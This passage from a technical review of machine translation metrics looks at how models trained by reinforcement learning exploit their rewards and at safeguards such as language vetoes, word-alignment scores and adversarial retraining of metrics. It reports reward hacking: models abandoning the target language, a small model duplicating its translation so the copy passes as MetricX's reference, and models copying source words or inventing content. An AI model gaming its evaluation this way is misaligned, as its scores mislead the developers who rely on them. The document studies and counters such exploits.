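In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a language check. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with BLEURT and a readability score as rewards. The model learned to avoid Chinese, because the readability score didn't require it. The table below shows the effect of adding a large penalty for text that a language identifier didn't recognize as Chinese. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the base model's.

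| Training | Not in Chinese | BLEURT | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.7% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Without language penalty | 68.7% | 0.62 | 33.2% |
| With language penalty | 1.2% | 0.70 | 71.5% |

The same identifier supplied the penalty and counted the failures, so the first column may overstate the improvement. The GPT-4o-mini comparison doesn't depend on the identifier and also shows a large improvement.

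Ichihara and colleagues also explain why training raised the reward at the expense of BLEURT. If a reward adds several uncorrelated scores, each score's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the score that varies less has little effect on training. Standardizing each score within the group before adding them makes both correlations 0.71. In the Chinese test, this alone cut the non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%, and adding the penalty cut them to 0.6%. A developer therefore can't judge an added check's influence from its weight without knowing how much its score varies.

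### WALAR

Liu and colleagues combined a language veto with an added score for word alignment in a method they call WALAR. It needs only untranslated text, so it can be used for languages with few existing translations. Their training set had 254,000 sentences covering 1,016 language directions. The reward is

$$
r(x,y) =
\begin{cases}
-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\
\text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F(x,y') & \text{otherwise}
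\end{cases}
$$

where $x$ is the source, $y$ the translation and $y'$ the translation with any passages in another language masked. $F$ measures how well the words of the two texts match.

To compute $F$, a multilingual network called BGE-M3 turns each word into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. The aligner links a source word and a translated word if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. With $A$ links, $m$ source words and $n$ translated words, recall is $A/m$ and precision is $A/n$. $F$ combines them:

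$$
F = \frac{2\,(A/n)(A/m)}{A/n + A/m} = \frac{2A}{m+n}
$$

Suppose a source sentence has 10 words. A 10-word translation with one link per word has $F = 1$ and earns 20 points. Leaving out two words lowers $F$ to 16/18, which earns 17.8 points. Adding five words that match nothing lowers it to 20/25, which earns 16 points. The omission loses about as many points as two minor errors would on MetricX's scale, and the addition loses about as many as four.

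The main experiment trained LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model. The scores below are averages for translation from and into seven representative languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that works on word pieces. Every output in the wrong language received the lowest XCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU, from | XCOMET, from | spBLEU, into | XCOMET, into |
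|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language veto | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| All three (WALAR) | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

With MetricX alone, the model almost stopped translating, despite a KL coefficient of 0.01. The language veto fixed this, but the outputs remained much longer than the human references, which averaged 62 tokens. The model had already been wordy before training, and MetricX did little to discourage this. Adding word alignment brought the length down to 65 tokens.

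Liu and colleagues describe the full reward as best on both XCOMET and spBLEU, but the XCOMET score was slightly higher without word alignment. The two metrics probably err in opposite directions. XCOMET may penalize added text too little, as MetricX does, while spBLEU gives higher scores to the literal wording that word alignment also rewards.

The choice of 20 as the weight raises the same question. On separate validation data, increasing the weight from 0 to 5 raised spBLEU from 12.88 to 18.32 and XCOMET from 73.58 to 73.99. Increasing it further to 20 raised spBLEU only to 19.71 and lowered XCOMET to 72.53. At 25, both scores were lower than at 20. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more for rare languages and considered XCOMET more vulnerable to exploitation. A weight of 5 would have given about 80% of the spBLEU gain with less pressure toward literal wording.

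Native speakers compared translations by LLaMAX before and after WALAR training, in random order.

| Direction | WALAR better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

This is good evidence that the whole method improved translation in these two directions. It doesn't show how much word alignment contributed, because the speakers didn't rate the version with only MetricX and the language veto. In a broader test with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the average score over about 1,400 directions rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100, though wrong-language outputs automatically got the lowest score here too.

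### A translation that served as its own reference

In a preliminary run, Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, on a QE reward alone. The model learned to write its translation twice. One output gave a Chinese translation, a line reading "Chinese translation:", and then the same translation again. MetricX scored this output −2.91, although the translation had turned USA Gymnastics into a general sports association.

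The trick worked because MetricX-24 takes all its inputs as one continuous text, with the reference, if there is one, after the translation. The second copy appeared where a reference would be and matched the translation perfectly. By the end, the small model produced a second copy in every output, while the larger Qwen3 and LLaMAX models never did.

A language veto wouldn't catch this, since both copies are in the right language. Word alignment might even reward it. Suppose each of the 10 source words in the earlier example links to its counterpart in both copies. Then $A = 20$ and $n = 20$, so $F$ rises from 1 to 40/30, or 1.33, which adds 6.7 points. Allowing each word only one link would lower $F$ to 20/30. A length rule is a simpler check, because the output is twice as long as it should be. A metric with no reference mode would avoid this trick.

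### Omissions and literal wording

Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence that word alignment reduces omissions in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*. For each source text, they collected translations from ChatGPT, a commercial translation service and a human translator. They measured each translation's coverage, the share of source words with a counterpart in the translation, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model to prefer the translation with the highest coverage over the one with the lowest.

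Three volunteers rated Chinese-to-English translations of the 100 test sentences on which the original model had its lowest COMET scores. The share of translations with no omissions rose from 56% to 80%, and the share with no invented content rose from 64% to 76%. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the original model's scores on those sentences were low partly by chance, which gives any other model an advantage in the comparison. On the full test sets, BLEU rose slightly and COMET fell slightly.

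Human translations often had the lowest coverage of the three. Some may have been poor, but good translators also depart from the source's wording. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) uses the number of unaligned source words to measure how freely a system paraphrases. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (2023) found that a GPT model left more source words unaligned than Microsoft Translator did on sentences with idioms, yet had a much higher COMET-QE score.

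The German idiom "Da liegt der Hund begraben" shows how large the bias can be. Each of its five words has a counterpart in the literal translation, "There lies the dog buried", so WALAR would add 20 points to that version's score. A good translation, "That's the heart of the matter", would get 7.3 points if the aligner linked only two word pairs. For the good translation to score higher overall, MetricX would have to rate the literal one almost 13 points lower, which is more than the penalty for two major errors.

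Word alignment also requires text to be split into words. Liu and colleagues left out most target languages written without spaces, though they used a tool to split Chinese text into words.

### Mistakes by the language identifier

Liu and colleagues used GlotLID, which identifies more than 1,600 languages, both in the reward and to count wrong-language outputs. Any errors GlotLID makes consistently would therefore go undetected in the reported fall to about 4%. A second identifier or native speakers would be a better check.

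Language identifiers are hardest to evaluate for the rarest languages, which WALAR is meant to help. *CommonLID* (2026) notes that the Bible is GlotLID's only training text for most of these languages. Many have no separate test data, so nobody can meaningfully measure GlotLID's accuracy on them. An identifier trained only on Bible text in a language may reject a correct translation of a sports report.

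Closely related languages are also hard to tell apart, as when WMT's identifier mistook Serbian for Croatian. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. In a test described in *OpenLID-v3* (2026), a native speaker reviewed a set of Nynorsk samples and found that 40% were also valid Bokmål. A veto that accepts only one label would wrongly reject many such sentences. Names, dates and very short texts also caused errors.

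False alarms from the language identifier mostly waste samples if they are random, but consistent ones change what the model learns, because training then favors whatever wording the identifier recognizes most easily. Accepting either label for closely related standards and skipping the check on very short texts would reduce this risk, but would also let some real errors through.

### Loopholes in the checks

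Each added check is another score that a model can exploit. Word alignment gives full credit for a word copied from the source, since the word matches itself. Liu and colleagues found that this could lead to translations with source-language words mixed in, which GlotLID often failed to detect. They added MaskLID to find and mask those passages, which is why the reward uses $y'$. Wu and colleagues had the same problem and used a BLEU limit to discard copied text from their training pairs.

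Copying can also raise a semantic metric's score directly. *Translation with Thought* reports a model that raised its reward by copying source words or writing vague paraphrases. Adding BLEU against a human reference stopped this, but BLEU can't be computed this way for text that nobody has translated.

The three checks catch different failures. BLEURT's universal hotel review was in German and could have passed a length check, but few of its words would align with an unrelated source. A doubled translation aligns well but fails on length. The Ulm translation with the wrong hour would probably pass all three checks, because it is in English, is a normal length and gives a time that an aligner could match to the one in the source.

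## Training the metric on synthetic errors and adversarial examples

When neither explicit checks nor an ensemble catches an error, developers can change the metric itself. They damage good translations, give them low scores and add these synthetic negatives to the metric's training data. This usually teaches the metric to penalize that kind of damage. It is much less certain that this stops a system searching for high scores from finding errors the metric overlooks.

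### The procedure

1. Find a failure. Run MBR decoding or another optimizer against the metric and read the winning translations, or compare them with the winners under a different metric.
2. Generate examples. Take translations that people have already rated and damage each one in a single known way.
3. Assign a score, either by subtracting a penalty from the original rating or by giving all examples of one type the same fixed score.
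4. Choose the mixing ratio of synthetic to real examples.
5. Retrain the metric on both together.
6. Test it on new damaged texts and on ordinary rated translations, then run the optimizer again.

Suppose raters gave a translation of the Ulm sentence 84 points out of 100. A program changes "4 p.m." to "6 p.m." and labels the copy 54. The 30-point difference can only come from the hour, because nothing else changed. A fixed score is simpler and suits damage that makes the original quality irrelevant, such as replacing the translation with an unrelated sentence. It is riskier for a small error, because the label doesn't reflect other errors the text may contain.

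The mixing ratio matters because the metric needs undamaged examples for contrast. If nearly every training example with a number had a wrong number, the metric could learn to penalize all numbers.

### Numbers and names in COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich followed this procedure in 2022, including the final step. They trained small translation models between German and English, drew 100 random samples per sentence and applied MBR decoding with COMET and with chrF++. For a German sentence about a musician leaving a band in 1970, decoding with chrF++ kept the year, but decoding with COMET changed it to 1980. In another case, decoding with COMET selected a translation that misspelled President Tebboune's name as "Tebboene".

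To measure the problem, they compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and the names of people with those in a human reference. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a correct item is missing or a wrong one appears. Even good translations score below 100, because a program counts "3 pm" and "15:00" as different. The two original versions of COMET were trained on different kinds of human ratings.

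| Translations | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (direct assessment) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

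Amrhein and Sennrich also read every number that the program flagged. About 3% of all numbers were false alarms, whichever metric selected the translation. Genuine errors made up 4.4% of all numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the first version of COMET and 16.6% with the MQM version.

Much of the MQM version's poor result came from the pseudo-references. When it chose the sample closest to two human translations instead, its number scores rose from 82.4 to 91.4 and from 77.1 to 86.0. The same change made little difference for the other version, so that version's weakness wasn't specific to MBR decoding.

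In a second experiment, Amrhein and Sennrich measured how much COMET penalizes an error. They kept the 100 pseudo-references fixed, introduced an error into one word or number in a human translation and recorded how far the translation's MBR score fell. The score fell by an average of 0.037 points for a wrong number, 0.068 for a wrong name and 0.232 for a wrong random noun. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, three times the drop for a wrong number.

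They suspected that the training data contained too few such errors. From the WMT data for 2017 to 2019, they took every translation between German and English that contained a number or a name. They added, deleted or replaced one digit or letter, or replaced a whole number. This added about 61,000 synthetic examples to about 640,000 real ones. They trained three new versions of COMET, subtracting a different penalty from the standardized original ratings for each. The table shows how much each version deducted for the same damage as before.

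| Penalty in training | Number | Name | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original COMET) | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 |
| 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 |

With the largest penalty, COMET deducted about ten times as much for a wrong number. It still ranked translation systems about as well as before, and its correlation with human ratings changed by an average of only 0.006.

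Amrhein and Sennrich then used this version in MBR decoding, with the results shown in the last row of the earlier table. For German to English, the number score rose from 90.3 to 92.7, closing about 40% of the gap to beam search. For English to German, the gap closed by only 16%. Beam search is a demanding standard because random samples contain more errors to begin with. But MBR decoding with BLEU or chrF++ used the same samples, and in every column at least one of them still did better than the retrained COMET.

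The improvement also carried over unevenly to errors that the training data didn't contain. Amrhein and Sennrich left out examples in which one whole name replaced another. Averaged over both directions, the deduction for that error rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while the deduction for adding one letter to a name rose from 0.05 to 0.37. The retrained metric penalized a misspelled name more than the name of the wrong person.

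Raising the share of synthetic data from about 10% towards 100% gradually shrank the gain in sensitivity, because the metric had fewer undamaged examples for contrast. Agreement with human ratings also declined slowly once the share passed 25%.

Their explanation is that XLM-R, the pretrained network inside COMET, represents different numbers in very similar ways, and does the same with rare names. Retraining on a modest amount of data may not undo that. They didn't test this, and the tenfold increase in the deduction suggests that the network could distinguish many of the numbers. The rest of the problem may be that a candidate with an error can still win when its better wording outweighs even a substantial deduction. No human raters judged the new selections, so the study doesn't show whether overall quality improved.

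### Seven failure types in MetricX-24

Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2024) applied the method to a wider range of failures in *MetricX-24*. They describe seven types of synthetic example, each with a score on the MQM scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

| Type | How the developers made it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | An empty string | 25 |
| Gibberish | Random words in the target language | 25 |
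| Unrelated translation | A fluent reference for some other sentence | 25 |
| Undertranslation | One sentence removed, or the last 20–80% of the words | 5–25 |
| Duplication | The translation written twice | 25 |
| Missing punctuation | A human reference without its final punctuation mark | 1 |
| Reference match | The human reference itself | 0 |

The last type is not an error. It teaches the metric to give a perfect score to a translation that matches the reference exactly.

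Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24 in two stages, first on direct assessments and then mainly on MQM ratings. Their final mixture had six types of synthetic example. They left out duplication because the metric learned to detect it anyway. They added one example of each type per 100 real examples in the first stage and one per 5,000 in the second, so the synthetic examples amounted to about 6% and 0.12% of the real data, respectively, far less than in the COMET experiment.

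For testing, they damaged newer translations in the same ways and counted how often the metric scored the damaged copy worse than the original. For reference matches, the metric had to score the reference above a system's translation. The table shows the percentage of correct rankings when the metric had a reference. "Hybrid" is the main version, which also works without a reference. The table omits gibberish because every version detected at least 99.7% of it.

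| Version | Empty | Unrelated | Under-translation | Duplication | Missing punctuation | Reference match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 57.8 | 38.1 | 66.0 | 94.0 |
| Hybrid, MQM only in stage two | 51.4 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 76.0 |
| Hybrid, adding direct assessments | 53.6 | 92.1 | 82.3 | 99.6 | 85.6 | 72.9 |
| Hybrid, adding synthetic examples | 94.1 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 85.0 | 79.9 |
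| Hybrid, adding both | 97.3 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 99.4 | 82.4 | 75.1 |

Detection of undertranslation rose from 57.8% in MetricX-23 to 96.3% in the final hybrid. Synthetic examples account for only part of that rise, because the version trained with direct assessments but no synthetic examples already reached 82.3%. Their effect is clearest for empty translations, where accuracy rose from 53.6% to 97.3%.

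The examples with missing punctuation didn't help. They may have done harm when the metric worked without a reference, since adding all the synthetic examples lowered its accuracy on this type from 73.9% to 69.3%. Juraska and colleagues suspect that the labels were wrong. They had assumed that every human reference was perfect, so a reference with a real error worth 5 points would still get a score of 1 after losing its full stop, and the metric would learn that a flawed text was nearly perfect.

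Accuracy on reference matches fell from 94.0% in MetricX-23 to 75.1%, but synthetic data didn't cause the fall, since accuracy without it was 76.0% or 72.9%. Juraska and colleagues suggest differences in the training data as the reason. Another reason may be that MetricX-24, unlike MetricX-23, takes the source sentence even when it has a reference, so it can detect a poor reference. A perfect score isn't desirable, because a system's translation is sometimes better than the human one.

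Adding synthetic examples to the version with direct assessments hardly changed its ordinary accuracy. Its agreement with raters on pairs of translations of the same segment changed by less than 0.7 points in every language pair. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

The test examples were made with the same methods as the training examples. They show that the metric can detect a translation cut off at the end, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect one missing a clause in the middle of a sentence. Juraska and colleagues didn't use the metric to select translations or train a model, so the tests don't measure how well it resists exploitation.

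MetricX-25 reuses the synthetic examples with a newer network. Its input also names the source and target languages, and the country where a language has several major dialects. This could help it detect Modern Standard Arabic in place of Egyptian Arabic, for example. Its scores can now exceed 25, because a long document can contain many errors, but the labels on the synthetic examples still stop at 25. A long translation with six major errors could therefore deserve a worse score than the label for an unrelated text. Juraska and colleagues consider this inconsistency minor because most synthetic examples are single sentences. They report better agreement with raters on individual segments than MetricX-24 had, but no results for separate failure types.

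### More realistic errors with SMAUG

Simple edits, such as deleting the end of a sentence or changing a random digit, often produce text that looks unlike a real translation error. In *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022) present SMAUG, a tool that uses language models to write more plausible errors through five kinds of change.

- For a wrong name, the tool hides a name and has a language model fill the gap, turning "John saw a movie with Bob" into "Mike saw a movie with Bob". It rejects the result if the new name is too similar to the old one.
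- For a wrong number, it does the same with a number but accepts small changes, because moving a decimal point can be serious.
- To reverse the meaning, it rewrites a verb with or without a negation. A second model then checks that the new sentence contradicts the old one.
- To insert content, it opens up to three gaps between words and has the model fill them. At least eight words must change.
- To remove content, it deletes the text between two punctuation marks, but never the first part of the passage.

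The automatic checks weren't enough, so Alves and colleagues reviewed the output by hand and kept about 50 examples of each kind per language pair. The tool could reverse meanings only in English and couldn't find names in Portuguese.

These examples were used to test metrics rather than train them. Each test paired a sound machine translation with a damaged copy of the human reference. This is harder than comparing a text with its own damaged copy, because the bad translation matches the reference almost word for word and the good one uses different wording. Most of the older metrics gave the higher score to the bad translation more often than to the good one. Newer metrics did much better, but errors in names and numbers remained the hardest to detect.

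Reference-free metrics did better than reference-based ones on all five kinds of error. Alves and colleagues conclude that reference-based metrics rely too heavily on words shared with the reference. This reliance would be dangerous in MBR decoding, where a candidate with one wrong number can otherwise match the pseudo-references closely.

### Synthetic hallucinations in XCOMET

In translation research, a hallucination is output largely unconnected to the source. In *XCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) added three kinds of synthetic hallucination to their metric's training data. The first replaces the translation with a random sentence. The second replaces it with the translation of a different but similar sentence, which is harder to detect. The third repeats a phrase of two to four words up to ten times, as in "What is the situation on the island the island the island".

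XCOMET predicts an overall score for a translation and marks the words it classifies as errors. Guerreiro and colleagues tested it by using SMAUG to damage English translations in which it had marked no errors, so that any error it marked afterwards would come from the damage. The table shows the percentage of damaged translations in which it still marked no errors. XL and XXL are the smaller and larger versions of XCOMET.

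| Damage | XL, Chinese–English | XXL, Chinese–English | XL, Hebrew–English | XXL, Hebrew–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | 3.7 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Changed negation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Replaced text | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Wrong number | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Wrong name | 3.7 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

XCOMET detected nearly all the wrong numbers. In Chinese-to-English translation, the larger version's score typically fell by about 20 points out of 100 when a number, name or negation was wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that COMET's weakness with numbers and names is now largely solved.

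The larger version missed 17% of the replacements in Chinese-to-English translations, more than three times as many as the smaller one. Some of these may not be real misses, because a language model filling a gap sometimes writes a harmless paraphrase.

They also tested whether the metric ranks real hallucinations below other bad translations, using more than 3,400 German-to-English translations with various errors. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination ranks below a randomly chosen translation of another kind. It was 0.83 for COMET, 0.87 for XCOMET-XL and 0.89 for XCOMET-XXL. For output with no connection to the source, XCOMET-XXL scored 0.96 and COMET scored 0.88. But for repetitive output, XCOMET-XXL scored 0.84, below COMET's 0.88, even though only XCOMET had trained on synthetic repetition. XCOMET-XL scored 0.92.

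Guerreiro and colleagues didn't train a version of XCOMET without the synthetic hallucinations, so the contribution of those examples is unknown. XCOMET also had a much larger network than COMET and was trained on other data with deliberate errors, including DEMETR. These differences may explain its success with numbers, which none of the synthetic hallucinations targeted. Guerreiro and colleagues didn't test XCOMET as an optimization target.

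### Why high test scores don't guarantee resistance

A challenge set usually compares a translation with its own damaged copy. Suppose the metric deducts $d$ points for the damage. It passes whenever $d$ is above zero, because nothing else differs. In a candidate pool, translations differ in many other ways. If the damaged candidate gains $b$ points for smoother wording or a flattering error, QE reranking prefers it to the correct one whenever

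$$
b > d
$$

Suppose $b$ averages zero across pairs of candidates, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A metric that always deducts 1 point for a wrong number would rank the wrong translation higher in 42% of pairs from the pool. With a deduction of 10 points, this falls to 2%. Both metrics would have an accuracy of 100% on the challenge set, so a developer should also report the size of the deduction and compare it with the usual spread of scores in a candidate pool, as Amrhein and Sennrich did with their second human translation.

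Hardening the metric can make selection worse in MBR decoding. When most pseudo-references contain an error that the correct translation avoids, the hardened metric deducts more from the correct translation for differing from them.

A low rate of missed errors can also look safer than it is. Suppose 5% of candidates leave something out, and the metric misses omissions independently at the rates measured for undertranslation when the metric has a reference. At MetricX-23's rate of 42%, about 93% of pools of 128 candidates would contain at least one omission that the metric misses. At MetricX-24's rate of just under 4%, about 21% would. That is a large improvement, but the search could still find a missed omission in those pools. Training a model against the metric could go further, because it can make the kinds of omission that the metric misses more common.

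An optimizer also isn't limited to the failures on the developer's list. Nobody would have thought to test BLEURT with hotel reviews.

### Learning from the optimizer's own output

Adversarial retraining takes its bad examples from the optimizer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, tried this while training Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to translate informal Chinese video subtitles into English. The reward came from a 72-billion-parameter model that had learned to tell GPT-4o's translations from those the smaller model produced before this training.

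This reward model distinguished the two correctly in 99.5% of pairs. But when Li and colleagues used it to train the translation model, the translations began to include content that wasn't in the source. The reward kept rising, while GPT-4o's ratings improved at first and then got worse. The trained model ended up worse than one that had only learned to imitate GPT-4o's translations. This is direct evidence that high accuracy on a fixed set of translations doesn't make a metric safe to optimize.

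Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed reward model, which had never trained on the kinds of translation that the translation model began to produce as it changed. Their method alternates between retraining the reward model and the translation model.

1. The current translation model translates a set of source texts.
2. The system pairs each translation with GPT-4o's and discards pairs that are nearly the same.
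3. The reward model trains to score GPT-4o's translation higher. Its data also include some translations from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget old exploits.
4. The translation model trains to raise its score from the new reward model, and the cycle starts again.

For a source $x$, a strong translation $y^s$ and a weak one $y^w$, the reward model minimizes

$$
-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^s) - r(x,y^w)\big)
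$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts the difference into a probability. If the strong translation leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If the translation model has found an exploit that puts its output 1 point ahead, the loss is 1.31. Retraining therefore concentrates on the outputs that currently fool the reward model.

The table gives the subtitle results. GPT-4o rated accuracy from 1 to 4, and CometKiwi was not part of the objective. The first round uses the original reward model.

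| Training | Accuracy rated by GPT-4o | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.52 | 64.0 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.9 |
| First round | 2.69 | 65.2 |
| Second round | 3.28 | 66.3 |
| Third round | 3.06 | 66.5 |

The first update to the reward model produced a clear improvement over imitation. The second lowered the accuracy rating, though the CometKiwi score rose slightly. GPT-4o is not an independent judge here, because it also wrote the translations the reward model learned to prefer. Li and colleagues found that three human raters' scores on some of the output were highly consistent with GPT-4o's.

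They blame the setback on the enormous range of possible translations, which a simple preference for one text over another may not constrain enough. The labels may be another cause, because the method always treats GPT-4o's translation as the better one, even when it is worse. If the translation model beats GPT-4o on 10% of sentences at first and on 40% later, the share of wrong labels grows from 10% to 40%. As the translation model improves, the reward model may increasingly learn to recognize GPT-4o's style instead of good translation.

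To make training more stable, Li and colleagues had the reward model also predict each translation's BLEU score. They tested this on WMT translations between English and Chinese.

| Training | BLEU, English–Chinese | CometKiwi, English–Chinese | BLEU, Chinese–English | CometKiwi, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 65.4 | 25.6 | 68.6 |
| Imitation | 38.8 | 71.4 | 32.2 | 71.9 |
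| Preferences only, first round | 33.3 | 69.6 | 28.3 | 69.9 |
| Preferences only, third round | 30.1 | 71.9 | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| Preferences and BLEU, first round | 34.8 | 69.1 | 29.5 | 70.2 |
| Preferences and BLEU, third round | 39.4 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 73.6 |

With preferences alone, BLEU fell from the first round to the third while CometKiwi rose, which may reflect exploitation or just freer translation. With predicted BLEU added, both rose, but the BLEU gain is weak evidence because BLEU had become part of the objective. CometKiwi was only 0.7 and 0.3 points higher than in the version without BLEU.

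Training on English and Chinese also affected other languages. After three rounds with both rewards, the CometKiwi score for English to German fell from 71.5 to 68.7. Imitation lowered it further, to 67.9. Li and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero and didn't test whether a small penalty would have prevented the drop in German or the setback on subtitles.

Adversarial retraining also takes a lot of compute. Each round retrains a reward model ten times the size of the translation model, in this case on 64 processors. A less compute-intensive variant for a metric such as COMET would run MBR decoding, have professional translators rate several hundred of the translations it selects, and add those ratings to the training data. Using human ratings would also avoid labelling a good translation as bad just because the optimizer found it.

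### Hardened metrics back under optimization

Amrhein and Sennrich, and the RIVAL team, optimized against their own metrics again after retraining them. The evidence on how MetricX-24 and XCOMET behave under optimization comes from later work by other researchers.

| Metric | Test on known failures | Optimization after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained COMET | Much larger deductions for wrong numbers and names | MBR decoding, with automatic counts of the errors |
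| MetricX-24 | High accuracy on most types | Later training runs by other researchers |
| XCOMET | Few errors missed | Later MBR decoding by other researchers, with human ratings |
| MetricX-25 | No results by failure type | No test by its developers |
| RIVAL's reward model | 99.5% accuracy before the first round | Three rounds of training, judged mainly by GPT-4o |

XCOMET shows the clearest contrast between the two kinds of test. It detected most of the text that SMAUG had added, but in Kovacs and colleagues' human evaluation, MBR decoding with XCOMET-XXL produced more errors, including the invented stock shortage, than greedy decoding did. The result might have been worse without the synthetic training, but nobody ran the same selection with an unhardened version to check.

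When MetricX-24 was used without a reference, it scored a translation followed directly by a copy of itself below the original 98% of the time. But in Liu and colleagues' preliminary run, a model later trained with the metric got a good score by putting a short heading between the two copies. The synthetic data may have contributed, because the reference-match examples trained the metric to give a perfect score when the text in the reference's position repeats the translation.

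Researchers could measure how much hardening helps by training the same metric with and without the synthetic examples, then using each version to select outputs from the same candidate pools. Raters would then score the outputs each version selected. These should include sentences prone to the targeted errors, since a random sample might contain too few wrong numbers or omissions to show a difference.

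## Fitting the safeguards into a compute budget

A hardened metric takes no more compute to run than the original, but an ensemble can multiply the compute needed to select a translation many times. The simplest way to compare compute use is to count metric calls per source sentence. One call scores one candidate, either against the source alone or against one pseudo-reference.

### Counting metric calls

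With $N$ candidates and $M$ pseudo-references, $K_q$ QE metrics and $K_r$ reference-based metrics need

$$
K_q N + K_r N M
$$

calls. One QE metric therefore needs 128 calls for 128 candidates, while MBR decoding with one metric needs 128 × 128 = 16,384.

If a QE metric first cuts the pool to 32, one metric of each kind needs 128 + 32 × 32 = 1,152 calls when only the remaining candidates serve as pseudo-references, and 128 + 32 × 128 = 4,224 when the discarded ones do too. The pseudocode published by Kovacs and colleagues covers only single-stage ensembles, so it doesn't show which set they used. But they describe the second stage as MBR decoding on the remaining candidates, and say that their two-stage ensembles take less compute than ordinary MBR decoding with one metric. Their best two-stage ensemble in the human evaluation used four reference-based metrics. It would need 16,512 calls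 with 128 pseudo-references, slightly more than ordinary MBR decoding, but only 4,224 with 32, so they very probably used the smaller set.

The table counts calls for a pool of 128 candidates.

| Selection method | Metric calls per sentence |
|---|---|
| QE reranking, with or without a likelihood term | 128 |
| QE reranking with five copies of the metric | 640 |
| QE filter to 32, then MBR with one metric | 1,152 |
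| Source-based MBR with 17 versions of the source | 2,176 |
| QE filter to 32, then MBR with four metrics | 4,224 |
| MBR with one metric, with or without SVD smoothing | 16,384 |
| One QE metric and four reference-based metrics, no filter | 65,664 |
| MBR with five copies of one metric | 81,920 |

Lexical metrics also add comparisons, which the table omits because they take so little time. Language and length checks need no metric calls, and a model trained toward a metric needs none after training.

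The filter saves the most compute on the four-metric ensemble, where savings matter most. It cuts the compute the ensemble needs by about 94% without worsening the human ratings.

### Why some calls cost much less than others

COMET embeds the source, the candidate and the reference separately, and a small network computes the score from the three embeddings. Producing the embeddings takes most of the compute, but the system can store and reuse them. With 128 samples that serve as both candidates and pseudo-references, it encodes 129 texts, including the source, and only the small network has to run for each of the 16,384 pairs.

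Cheng and Vlachos (2023) measured the effect of encoding each text only once in *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, using about 256 candidates and 256 pseudo-references. Encoding took 1.1 seconds per sentence, and the 65,000 or so comparisons took another 1.9 seconds. At the same encoding speed, re-encoding both texts for every comparison would have taken more than four minutes.

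BLEURT and MetricX-24 can't reuse embeddings in this way because they read the candidate and the reference together. The choice of metric can thus determine whether scoring or generation uses most of the budget. When Chen and colleagues ran MBR decoding with COMET on 512 candidates from three language models, generating the candidates took 53.5 seconds per sentence and choosing among them took 1.4 seconds. In *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms*, Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues (2024) used MetricX on pools of up to 1,024 candidates. They estimate that sampling took 500 processors five hours per language pair, while scoring every pair of samples took 2,000 processors of an older type a day.

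A developer should therefore time both generation and scoring before trying to speed up either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, two methods that reduced only the scoring made the whole process at most 1.05 times as fast, while stopping generation early saved far more time.

### Faster approximations of MBR decoding

**Pruning** drops weak candidates before the system has compared them with every pseudo-reference. Cheng and Vlachos proceed as follows with COMET.

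1. Score every candidate against eight pseudo-references.
2. Draw eight of these at random with replacement, 500 times over, and record how often each candidate scores at least as high as the current leader. This reuses the existing scores.
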